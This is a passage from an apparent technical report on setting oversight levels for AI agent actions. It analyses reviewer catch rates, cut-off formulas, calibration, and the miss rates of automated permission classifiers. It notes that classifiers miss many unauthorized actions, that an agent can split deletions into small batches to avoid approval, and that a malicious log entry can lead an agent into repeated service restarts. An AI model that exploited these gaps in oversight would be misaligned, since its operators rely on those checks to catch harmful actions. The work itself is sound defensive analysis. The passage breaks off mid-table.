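The comparison with SILs is only illustrative. Unlike the reliability of tested equipment, a reviewer's catch rate changes with the prompt, the number of earlier prompts and the kind of danger, as the table shows. The risk reduction factor also weights every dangerous action equally, so it overstates the protection if the missed actions are the most harmful ones. It doesn't account for false alarms either, so a reviewer who refused everything would have an infinite factor even though the agent would be useless.

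A company also cannot multiply the factors of two reviewers unless their mistakes are independent. For Anthropic's testers and classifier, multiplication gives 10.5, which would just reach SIL 1. But the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Together they missed 110 commands, so the real factor is 9.6. Ghanem warns about this pattern, in which some cases are hard for both reviewers. A person who sees the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is even less independent.

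These results suggest that a higher oversight level does not always give more protection. The levels rank how much a person is involved, so an action at level 0 with a good automatic check can be safer than one at level 2 without it. A company should therefore keep the automatic check at level 2 alongside human approval.

### Review afterwards and human takeover

There is less evidence on the other levels. Level 1 stops harm only if someone does the review, notices the error and can still undo it. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents do. For the rest, level 1 would be new work, and a company that assigns it without setting aside time will in effect have level 0.

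When a person reviews an action after it happens, the benefit depends as much on whether the action can be undone as on whether the reviewer notices the mistake. If an employee checks every deletion the next morning and notices 76% of the wrong ones, but a restore works only half the time, the review averts 38% of the loss. An employee who had to approve each deletion beforehand would avert more, even if they caught only 45% of the wrong ones.

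Level 3 should give the most protection, because nothing happens unless a person does it. But Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires that person to know enough about the situation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that people who handle only rare exceptions may lose touch with how the system normally behaves. A database administrator who receives the agent's list and runs the command without checking it provides little more protection than someone who clicks "approve".

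Before seeing the agent's list, the administrator could write down which customers to remove, which is one remedy. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 people in which measures that force this kind of independent thinking reduced overreliance on AI, while explanations did not. Participants most disliked the measures that worked best, so a company that judges measures by user satisfaction would probably drop those.

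### Sampled audit against approval of every action

Reviewers may become careless when they have to approve many actions. If so, thoroughly auditing a sample might catch more dangerous actions than requiring approval for every action, for the same amount of reviewer time.

Suppose approving an action takes t seconds and catches a share h of dangerous actions, while a careful audit takes T seconds and catches a share a. In the time it takes to approve everything, reviewers can audit a random t/T of the actions. They will then find a × t/T of the dangerous ones, so the audit finds more if

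a / T > h / t.

Hossain and colleagues' results favor approval over auditing when reviewers are fresh. With the short approval prompt, reviewers spent 16.3 seconds per action and caught 45% of the unsafe actions. In the same total time, reviewers could have audited 49% of the actions with the organized evidence and caught 37% of the unsafe ones.

Whether an audit catches more than tired reviewers do depends on how fast the reviewers click. If they catch 5% of dangerous actions and spend three seconds on each prompt, an audit that takes the same total time covers 9% of actions and catches almost 7% of the dangerous ones. If they spend two seconds, the audit catches slightly less than 5%. This calculation assumes that auditors stay as careful as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were over 12 requests. If the audit happens after the actions, some of the harm it finds can't be undone. In the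 three-second case, it then averts more harm than the reviewers do only if the company can reverse at least 73% of the harm it finds.

A random audit therefore catches few dangerous actions, even when it beats approval. Auditing the riskiest actions should catch more. Jarmak cites a study of covert misbehavior by agents in which targeted review detected more than blanket review. Jarmak also recommends sampling some actions that the monitor did not flag, since nobody would otherwise learn what it misses.

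A random sample is better for measuring how often an agent goes wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if 2% of an agent's selections are wrong, 149 audits by a perfect auditor have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the agent has made 1,000 selections or 100,000. An auditor who catches 76% of errors would need 196 audits for the same chance. Finding the cause of one error can prevent many others.

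The auditor's accuracy also limits more sophisticated methods. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an AI's confidence scores to choose which decisions to audit, and guarantees that, in the long run, no more than a chosen share of errors escapes review. The guarantee assumes that the auditor is always right. If 5% of errors escape review and the auditor misses 24% of the rest, about 28% of all errors get through.

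The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets worse with each further review. Sending 64% of 125 actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all 125 let 57% through. But the simulation assumes the fatigue it is supposed to show, and Turan says a study with real reviewers is necessary. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% supports the hypothesis, while Yan's result provides no evidence that fewer prompts lead to better decisions.

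A fair test would randomly assign reviewers either to approve every action or to audit a sample, with equal working time and the same agent. Each reviewer would need hundreds of actions, with a few dangerous ones planted at random positions. The hypothesis would be wrong if the people approving every action caught at least as many of the dangerous ones as the auditors, even late in long sessions. This could happen if auditors tire just as quickly, or if the decline in Anthropic's study came from differences between testers. The test should also measure how much harm remains after any recovery, because an audit could find more errors and still prevent less damage.

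Even if sampling proved clearly better, that would not settle how to handle the database deletion. A random 9% sample would miss the deletion 91% of the time, and if the backup were unusable, finding the error the next morning would not restore the records.

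## Setting cut-offs and testing calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in decisions about oversight. A signal is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 2% of the deletions given a 2% chance of being wrong turn out to be wrong. A rule is calibrated if someone has set its cut-offs so that the remaining harm meets a stated target. A company can have either one without the other. It might know the error rate of every action and still have chosen cut-offs of $10, $500 and $20,000 because they are round numbers. Or it might use a model that doubles every probability and get the right oversight levels by doubling the cut-offs.

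### Dividing a tolerable risk among actions

IEC 61508 requires a company to decide how much risk is acceptable before it applies the standard. *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) describes firms that copy the standard's example risk graph into their procedures, apparently without first setting a risk target. The graph still produces a safety integrity level (SIL) for every hazard, but without a target nobody can tell whether that level is high enough.

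Pearce and colleagues give the example of a furnace whose tubes can overheat and rupture when too little gas flows through them. On a plant where this is one of only three potentially fatal hazards, the sensors that shut the furnace down might need SIL 1. On a plant with 100 such hazards, the same sensors might need SIL 3. The acceptable risk applies to the whole plant, so each hazard's share is about 33 times smaller on the second plant. A function that needed a risk reduction factor of 40 on the first plant would need about 1,300 on the second, which is SIL 3. One that needed only 20 on the first would need SIL 2 on the second. They add that the second plant should first try to reduce its hazards at source.

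*Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511* (Wass, 2004) works through such a calibration. The UK's safety regulator considers it unacceptable for an industrial activity to kill 50 people once in 5,000 years. Wass aims for a tenth of that frequency, once in 50,000 years, and assumes that accidents with fewer deaths may be proportionally more frequent. A single death is then tolerable once in 1,000 years for the whole site. If the site has 100 hazards, each may cause a death once in 100,000 years. For an event that would happen once in ten years, with people nearby a tenth of the time and no chance of escape, the graph has to require a risk reduction factor of 1,000. On a site with ten such hazards, a factor of 100 would be enough. Wass believes 100 hazards is typical of many industrial sites, but a company that uses the graph should count its own hazards.

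For a fixed tolerance of total loss, the more actions AI agents take, the lower the acceptable risk per action. Suppose a company will tolerate one serious loss a year. If its agents take 1,000 actions a year, the remaining risk per action can average one in a thousand. If they take a million, it can average only one in a million. If the company tests an agent on 1,000 actions a year and then expands to a million with the same cut-offs, it accepts a thousand times as much expected harm.

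Most of those million actions are harmless reads, which don't need a share of the allowance. If 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 8,000 actions share it equally and each may have a risk of one in 8,000. The database deletion's 2% risk is 160 times that, and no reviewer tested so far reduces risk by a factor of 160. A backup that works 95% of the time and a check that stops 89% of wrong deletions would together reduce the 2% to about one in 9,100, if they fail independently. The company could also give the deletion a larger share, since it happens only once, and give its routine payments smaller shares.

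A target doesn't show whether further protection is worth its price, so Wass also compares the cost of protection with the value of the deaths it would prevent. A hazard that kills one person every 100,000 years on average causes 0.0002 expected deaths over 20 years. The regulator values preventing a death at a high-hazard site at £10 million, so spending about £2,000 to remove most of that risk would be reasonable.

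### Cut-offs from the cost of review

The same kind of comparison gives a cut-off for human approval. Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, L the loss and c the cost of one review. Review pays when

p × d × L > c,

so the cut-off for p is c / (d × L). With a loss of 50,000 dollars and 20 dollars of staff time per review, the results are:

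| Catch rate | Cut-off without a working backup | Cut-off with a backup that works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers | 0.29% | 5.9% |
| 89%, like the auto mode classifier on the same commands | 0.045% | 0.90% |

The deletion's 2% chance of being wrong is above both cut-offs in the first column, so review is worth its 20-dollar cost even if the reviewer is careless. In the second column, 2% falls between the cut-offs, so after a successful trial restore, review is worth the cost only if the reviewer stops more than 40% of wrong deletions.

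A worse reviewer should see fewer actions, because each review prevents less harm. This may seem backwards to a company that responds to careless approvals by requiring more approvals.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that only a cut-off of this kind minimizes expected cost. In their model, a person who takes over a decision never makes a mistake, so d is 1 and the cut-off is c / L, or 0.04% in this example. Their proof also requires perfectly calibrated probabilities.

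The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of them and each refusal costs B dollars, review pays only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with well-organized evidence stopped 75.8% of unsafe requests and refused 14.2% of legitimate ones. If each wrong refusal costs $100 in extra work, the cut-off rises from 0.053% to 0.090%.

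The formula also treats d as fixed, but a lower cut-off means more prompts, and reviewers may pay less attention to each. Suppose reviewers already check 100 actions with an expected loss of 250 dollars each. If one more prompt lowers their catch rate by 0.1 percentage points across all 100, it adds 25 dollars of expected loss, more than the review itself costs. The best cut-off is then higher than the formula suggests, but nobody has measured the decline well enough to say by how much.

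Automated checks are so cheap that their price hardly matters. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested a model that judges tool calls for 0.46 dollars per thousand. Even if it caught only half of the wrong deletions, it would pay for itself at a probability of harm of about one in 50 million. A company can therefore run such a check on every action, and only the cost of false alarms limits its use.

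### Cut-offs for several sizes of loss

The formula assumes a single loss, but a wrong deletion could remove ten active customers or thousands. Weather services have a similar problem, since a storm may bring moderate or extreme rain. Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a way to set warning levels from a matrix for events with several possible severities.

They use nested severity categories. In their example for Sydney, the categories are more than 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain in 24 hours, so 210 mm counts in all three. They give this pair of forecasts to show what can go wrong when the categories are separate instead:

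| Forecast | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse | Warning with separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | None |
| B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | Yellow |

Forecast A is clearly more threatening, but each of its probabilities falls just below the 10% needed for a warning. With nested categories, its probabilities are 27%, 18% and 9%, and it also gets a yellow warning.

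The forecaster estimates a probability for every category, which selects one cell in each column of the matrix, and the warning is the highest level among those cells. In the Sydney example, a 66% chance of more than 100 mm gives only a yellow warning, but the chance of more than 200 mm is above 10%, which raises the warning to orange. For the database, a company would estimate the chances of losing at least $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, look up the oversight level for each, and apply the strictest. The company then takes a large loss into account even when a small one is more likely, and nobody has to choose between entering the typical loss and the worst one.

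The probability thresholds depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f, the threshold is C_f / (C_f + C_m). Taggart and Wilke illustrate this with a fictitious river town:

| River height | Consequence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | A causeway floods and traffic has to detour | 1 | 50% | Yellow |
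| Over 4 m | Low-lying areas flood and the school closes | 3 | 25% | Orange |
| Over 6 m | A levee fails and floodwater isolates a third of the town | 4 | 20% | Red |

This agrees with the formula for human approval. An unnecessary approval costs 20 dollars, while a missed approval costs the average amount the review would have saved, minus those 20 dollars. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a missed approval costs 6,780 dollars, and 20 / (20 + 6,780) is again 0.29%.

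### Scoring a rule after the fact

Taggart and Wilke also show how to score forecasts once the outcome is known. For a threshold t, a false alarm scores t, a miss scores 1 − t, and a correct forecast scores 0, so lower is better. At the 20% threshold for a red warning, a false alarm scores 0.2 and a miss scores 0.8.

Under these penalties, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If the real probability is p, the expected penalty is (1 − p) × t for forecasting "above the threshold" and p × (1 − t) for forecasting "below". The first is smaller exactly when p is greater than t.

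The total score adds up the penalties for every combination of severity category and threshold, weighted by importance. In the Sydney example, 136 mm of rain fell. With equal weights, a forecaster who gave a 66% chance of more than 100 mm scores 0.5, and one who called all three categories unlikely scores 1.8. A variant called the warning score counts only the thresholds at which the warning level changes. For the river town, the weights are 1 for the boundary between no warning and yellow, 3 for the boundary between yellow and orange, and 10 for the boundary between orange and red.

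They tested both scores on six fictitious forecasters over a million simulated days of summer and winter temperatures:

| What the forecaster knows and does | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the climate, so never warns | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Also knows the seasonal conditions | 0.188 | 0.098 |
| Also knows the current weather systems | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Same knowledge, but uses thresholds that are too low | 0.069 | 0.035 |
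| Same knowledge, but uses thresholds that are too high | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| Same knowledge, but picks wrong cells that give the same warning | 0.218 | 0.033 |

Both scores rank the forecasters correctly. The warning score almost triples when a forecaster lacks information about current weather systems, but rises by only 5% to 6% when a forecaster uses the wrong thresholds. This suggests that better information about an action helps more than fine-tuning its cut-off. However, the wrong thresholds in this test were off by at most a factor of two, and a company that has never calculated its cut-offs could be much further off.

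A company could score its own rules in the same way. Suppose a log contains 1,000 similar deletions, of which five were wrong, and the cut-off is 0.29%. Sending all of them to a reviewer makes 995 unnecessary requests and scores 2.9. Sending none scores 5.0, and sending 300, including four of the five wrong ones, scores 1.9. Multiplying these scores by 6,800 gives the cost in dollars, so the best rule, sending 300, costs $12,700, while reviewing everything costs $19,900.

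Calibration is harder to test here than in weather forecasting, because a warning doesn't change how much rain falls, but a refused deletion never happens. The log therefore can't show whether the deletion would have been wrong, so someone has to examine a sample of the refused actions to find out.

A case from December 2023 shows why a yes/no signal is a poor basis for choosing among several levels of oversight. During Tropical Cyclone Jasper in Queensland, a single run of a European weather model predicted 57 mm of rain for Cairns, which implied no chance of even a moderate event. A set of 51 runs put the chance of extreme rain at about 15%, enough for an orange warning. The city got 370 mm, which was severe but not extreme. A tool label limited to "safe" or "dangerous" has the same limitation as the single run, because it can't give an action an intermediate probability.

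### Testing probability estimates

Cut-offs such as 0.29% and 0.045% require very precise probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a type of deletion goes wrong less than 0.29% of the time, a company needs about 1,000 checked deletions with no errors. A cut-off of 0.045% requires about 6,700. Most companies lack such a record for any one kind of action, so they may be tempted to ask a language model for the probability.

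DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how closely eight models' confidence matched their accuracy on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and approving loans. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to hand a decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high.

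None of these tasks involved tool calls, and newer models may do better. But even a small bias is a problem at the low cut-offs for high-stakes actions. If a model underestimates its chance of error by one percentage point, a 0.29% cut-off is effectively 1.29%.

Models do much better when they have relevant records. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked them to estimate how often an AI agent succeeds on cybersecurity tests, given the results of other agents. The two frontier models had average calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one test, the error was largest for an agent that was better than any in the data, so the models had to extrapolate. These estimates are good enough for most purposes, but even the smallest average error, 1.6 points, is more than five times the 0.29% cut-off.

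If a score is consistently too high or too low, a company can correct it with past outcomes. The runtime safety system in *NEXUS* (2026) uses Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to convert raw scores into probabilities. This reduced the calibration error of its risk score by a factor of about 6.5. The data were 428 synthetic cases, with about 64 held back for the final test. On those cases, cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.30 did almost exactly as well as 0.70 and 0.75, so the test was too small or too easy to show which cut-offs were right.

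A signal can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which actions to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deletions are wrong. One rater gives every deletion a 2% chance of error. Another gives 20% to a group of 100 that contains all the wrong ones, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a company decide which deletions to check. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), is 0.0196 for the first rater and 0.016 for the second, where lower is better. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) therefore recommends the Brier score as the main target and calibration error as an alarm. It also warns that no cut-off can make up for a signal that is confidently wrong. If a model gives a disastrous deletion a 0.001% chance of error, only a rule that sends almost everything to a person will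 catch it.

A company can also set the rule's cut-off directly, without calibrated probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to use labeled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit on average. The method, conformal risk control, allows for the small number of examples by counting one additional future case as an error. With 52 known dangerous actions and a limit of 10%, the cut-off can miss up to four of them, because (4 + 1) / (52 + 1) is 9.4%. A stricter version keeps the error rate below the limit with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Both guarantees hold only if future actions come from the same distribution as the examples, and the tests of automated raters show how much results can change when the distribution differs.

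### Error rates of automated risk raters

Most tests of automated raters report misses and false alarms at one cut-off and do not check whether the raters' probabilities are calibrated. The results for the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode vary more than those for almost any other rater.

In Anthropic's March 2026 results, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes but also the least precise. It represents nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

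The classifier's quick first pass alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it wrongly flagged 8.5% of the real calls. The second pass removes most of these false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the costs of misses and needless blocks, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous and each miss costs $5,000 on average, the second pass saves money when a needless block costs more than about 64 cents. A block may cost less than that when it only makes the agent try another way.

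Dangerous actions are so rare that most blocks are false alarms, even with both passes. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would wrongly block about 48 harmless calls for every dangerous one it stopped. A block is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't mean the action is probably dangerous.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks, such as deleting old files or canceling jobs, that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorized actions and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized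 ones.

The table compares results for the same product, although Anthropic changed the classifier between some of the tests:

| Test set | Unauthorized or dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic) | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
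| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Real actions beyond what employees wanted (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 other calls |
| The 128 ambiguous tasks, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| The 128 ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% | 20% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier at Anthropic's request. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that this rate doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

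The checkers in other products did no better on the ambiguous tasks. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex checker approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). For all three products, they found no statistically significant evidence that the checker blocked out-of-scope actions more often than permitted ones.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

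The most important difference is whether the rater could have known the rule that made an action dangerous. Anyone can see that sending company secrets to an unknown website is wrong, but deleting a colleague's old files looks the same as deleting one's own unless the user has said whose files to delete. Most of the unauthorized actions in Yang and colleagues' test broke unstated rules like this, and stating the rules cut the three products' miss rates on those actions from 67–92% to 8–26%.

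Stronger models did not solve the problem. Codex's checker missed 82 of the 84 actions with a stronger model and 77 with the usual model in the same rerun. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

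Clearer rules also helped in Beno's test. Beno had 24 models judge synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence definitions, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of rule violations but would have interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. When the rules came with examples of what they did and did not cover, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. On scenarios written later, the figures were 95.6% and 6.7%. The study doesn't establish that the models' probabilities are calibrated. Beno's company also sells a product that uses these rules.

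The 30.6% also shows how false alarms add up when any one of many signals can stop an action. Jev wrongly applied each rule to only about 2.5% of the actions the rule didn't cover, but it checked 23 rules at once. A company that uses the maximum of many signals needs a higher cut-off for each signal than it would if it used only one.

Raters can also lack information about the action itself. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, a command that normally removes temporary files but can delete the source code, depending on a file in the project. They built 102 tasks with a harmful tool and 102 "safe twins" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a rater that reads only the request and command cannot tell the two apart.

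Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a model what changed before the model decides whether to block the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state.

| Test set | Tasks that ended in harm with Caper | With six existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harm mostly related to the request or project | 6.7% | 14.8–21.2% |
| Harm hidden inside a tool | 7.8% | 35.3–94.1% |

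Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. These figures count harmful outcomes, so they are not directly comparable to miss rates. The method works only for effects that the system can undo, which is why Caper disables outside network access. It would suit the customer database well. The company could make a copy from the backup, which would also test the backup, then run the deletion on the copy and compare the removed customers with recent orders.

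Some of the difference comes from which actions a test counts. In Ji and colleagues' study, 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The 81% miss rate includes these edits, so it reflects the protection a user gets. For the classifier itself, the miss rate was 70.3% among the 160 actions it saw. Anthropic's 52 real actions are selected in another way, because the set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

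Miss rates also depend on how large the action looks. According to Machine Heart, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it was broadest. A test with many mass deletions will therefore produce a lower miss rate than one with many small errors. Yang and colleagues found a related problem in Codex, which rates authorization and risk separately. Even after the requests stated the rules, Codex approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk, usually because they were small or reversible. The ratings were reasonable, but the rule for combining them let low impact offset a lack of permission. A rule that blocked every poorly authorized action would have stopped all 16.

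People may not agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label 125 difficult actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "cautious" reviewer considered 45 safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Overall agreement among all three was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the same actions, a model that scored risk from 0 to 100 could avoid every miss only with a cut-off so low that it flagged nearly all the safe actions. Turan chose the actions to be hard, and human reviewers might agree more or less than simulated ones, but a miss rate always depends on whose labels the test uses.

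High accuracy can also come from an easy mix of cases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicted the risk tier of an agent's next tool call from the model's internal activity. One predictor was right on 90.3% of 987 calls, but 818 of its correct answers were for low-risk calls and only 24 were for medium-risk calls. A cut-off between running freely and waiting for approval would often fall in the medium tier.

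The results for severity are better. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three models rate the severity of an agent's actions on a seven-level scale based on reversibility, effects on other people and expanded privileges. Their ratings matched a fixed program's in 86% to 97% of 188 cases, though half of these cases were harmless, which makes agreement easier. All three models underrated every chain of escalating actions, such as sending out a file and then deleting it, because they rated only the worst single step.

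A company should therefore measure its rater's catch rate on its own actions, including vague requests and errors that nobody flagged at the time. For a loss of 50,000 dollars and a check that costs 20 dollars, the cut-off rises from 0.042% to 0.21%, a factor of five, as the miss rate rises from 5.7% to 81%. The probability of error is usually even less certain than the cut-off. The deletion's 2% is based on only 50 checked selections, so its confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, a factor of about 200. The low end falls between those two cut-offs, so the company would learn more from checking a few hundred past selections than from testing the classifier again.

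## What happens at the boundaries between levels

A cut-off turns a gradual change in risk into a sudden change in oversight. Without a working backup, every customer record the agent deletes adds 2.5 cents to the expected loss, because there is a 2% chance of losing $1.25. Deleting 20,000 records has an expected loss of $500, which reaches the illustrative cut-off for level 2, so an employee has to approve it first. Deleting 19,999 records falls under level 1, so an employee reviews the list of deletions the next morning, when it is too late to restore them.

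Any rule with only a few levels has steps like this, as well as range compression within each level. The steps are harder to defend when the ratings behind them are rough. Narayanan and Nagaraj score 17 example agents. One of them, which values collateral, gets 15.8 points, just above the 15.2 needed for Tier 2. Its harm rating is 7 out of 10, and two careful raters could easily differ by one point. A rating of 6 would lower the score to 14.0 and put the agent in Tier 3, where validation requires 50 samples of its reasoning instead of 200.

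### Noise near a cut-off

Suppose a rater scores risk from 0 to 100, actions scoring 70 or more need approval, and the rater's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. An action with a true score of 68 is wrongly sent for approval if the rater scores it at least 2 points too high, which happens 31% of the time. For an action with a true score of 60, the rater would have to score it at least 10 points too high, which happens less than 1% of the time. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 3.2% of all actions get the wrong level, and nearly all of these have true scores within eight points of the cut-off.

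AI judges show this pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model estimated whether the same answers met a grading criterion five times, with a cut-off of 0.5. On one set of answers, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, all of them with an average estimate within 0.1 of the cut-off. Other judges are much less stable. The two in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared pairs of answers to 29 questions and reversed about 14% of their verdicts on identical input, with one judge reaching 56% on a single question.

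Overall results can hide these changes. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge without changing anything, the total score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. So a company that gets the same catch rate in two tests of its risk rater can't assume that the rater caught the same actions both times. The judge graded answers rather than risks, but Claude Code's checker was also unstable when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions.

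Choosing the wrong oversight level wastes little money when an action's risk is close to a cut-off that balances the cost of review against its benefit. For reviewers like Anthropic's testers, that cut-off was a 0.29% chance of error. Reviewing a deletion with a 0.25% chance of error costs $20 and saves $17 on average, so a rater who sends it to a person by mistake wastes an average of $3.

Retries are a bigger problem. An action whose true score is 72 has a 31% chance of being rated below 70. If the agent proposes it three times and the rater scores it afresh each time, the chance of at least one rating below 70 is 67%. The software should store the first rating and reuse it until a relevant fact changes.

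### Small risks that add up

If a company lets actions run freely when their chance of harm is under 0.1%, 100 independent actions with a 0.05% chance each will all run. The chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, which is 49 times the cut-off for a single action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious log entry and keeps restarting a service. The agent has permission to restart it, and each restart looks acceptable, but the restarts together keep the service offline.

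The same thing can happen to the customer database if the agent deletes 200 records at a time, perhaps because the database limits the size of a batch. Each batch has an expected loss of $5, below the $10 cut-off for level 1. The agent can therefore remove all 40,000 records in 200 batches at level 0, although a single deletion of the same records would need approval. (An agent or user could also split a task deliberately, which is a form of gaming.)

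Even when the risks of many small actions add up to a large total, reviewing each action separately may not be worthwhile. If a $20 review would save only $10 on each of 100 small actions, reviewing them one by one loses money. But a person may be able to check all 100 together. If that check catches the same share of errors, it saves $1,000, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

The 4.9% also depends on the actions failing independently. The 200 deletion batches all use the same selection rule, so they would probably all be right or all be wrong, with a 2% chance of losing the full $50,000. If each batch had an independent 2% chance of error, at least one would almost certainly be wrong, but the loss would usually be small. The expected loss is $1,000 in both cases.

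Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found signs that agents' errors also cluster in time. Statistical models predicted the timing of an agent's next error better when they took earlier errors into account, both in coding sessions and in a separate set of multi-step tasks. The analysis is exploratory, and the coding test contained only 52 errors in 78 sessions. If the pattern is real, an agent's average error rate underestimates the chance of another error just after a mistake, and a company should raise the oversight level for a while.

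### How people respond to the boundary

People may treat a boundary as more important than the risk on either side of it. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre research group at Cambridge, summarizes randomized studies by Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman of colored risk matrices, including a design in which one cell could have two colors. Participants were biased toward moving a risk from one color to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The researchers recommend avoiding color when a matrix is meant to inform rather than persuade.

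The leaflet reports no sample sizes, effect sizes or replications for these studies, so it gives reason to expect the bias but not a way to predict its strength. The result for numerate people is the most worrying for AI oversight because they are likely to design the rules and read the reports.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two improvements. The first lowers an action's expected loss from $510 to $490, and the second lowers another action's from $15,000 to $600. The second removes 720 times as much risk, but only the first changes an oversight level, so someone who looks mainly at the levels would choose it. The first improvement also removes the need for an approval each time the action occurs. This is a legitimate benefit, but a report on risk should list it separately from the reduction in expected loss.

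People can also worry more about one risk than another when both have the same label. Leeds University Business School's *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026) reports that people in the UK tended to worry more about an amber warning for a likely, moderate event than one for an unlikely, severe event. Reviewers might similarly be less careful with a level 2 request that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe than with one that is likely to cause moderate harm.

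Showing reviewers the chance and size of the loss in plain text may help. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) found that matrices were not always better than text in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. According to the Winton Centre, people who used an ordinary matrix answered 7 of 18 questions about which risk was worse correctly. With a matrix whose scales and cells grew as the risk increased, people answered 11 correctly.

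### Margins and separate cut-offs

JCGM (2012), an international committee that writes measurement guides, describes a standard way for inspectors to handle noise when they measure manufactured parts. They can accept a part only if its measurement is inside the limit by a margin, called a guard band. With a margin of two standard deviations, the chance of accepting a bad part is at most 2.3%. For the risk score, this margin means requiring approval from a score of 62 instead of 70, so an action with a true score of 70 would run without approval only 2.3% of the time.

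However, the margin only moves the noisy boundary to 62, where it affects safer actions. JCGM notes that reducing one kind of error this way increases the other.

Separate cut-offs for raising and lowering a level are an alternative when the software rates something repeatedly, such as an agent's behavior during a session. The agent moves to the stricter level when its score reaches 70 and returns only when the score falls below 62. This table shows how often an agent would be at the stricter level if its true score stayed the same and each rating had an independent error:

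| True score | One cut-off at 70 | Cut-off at 62, with a margin | Raise at 70, lower below 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
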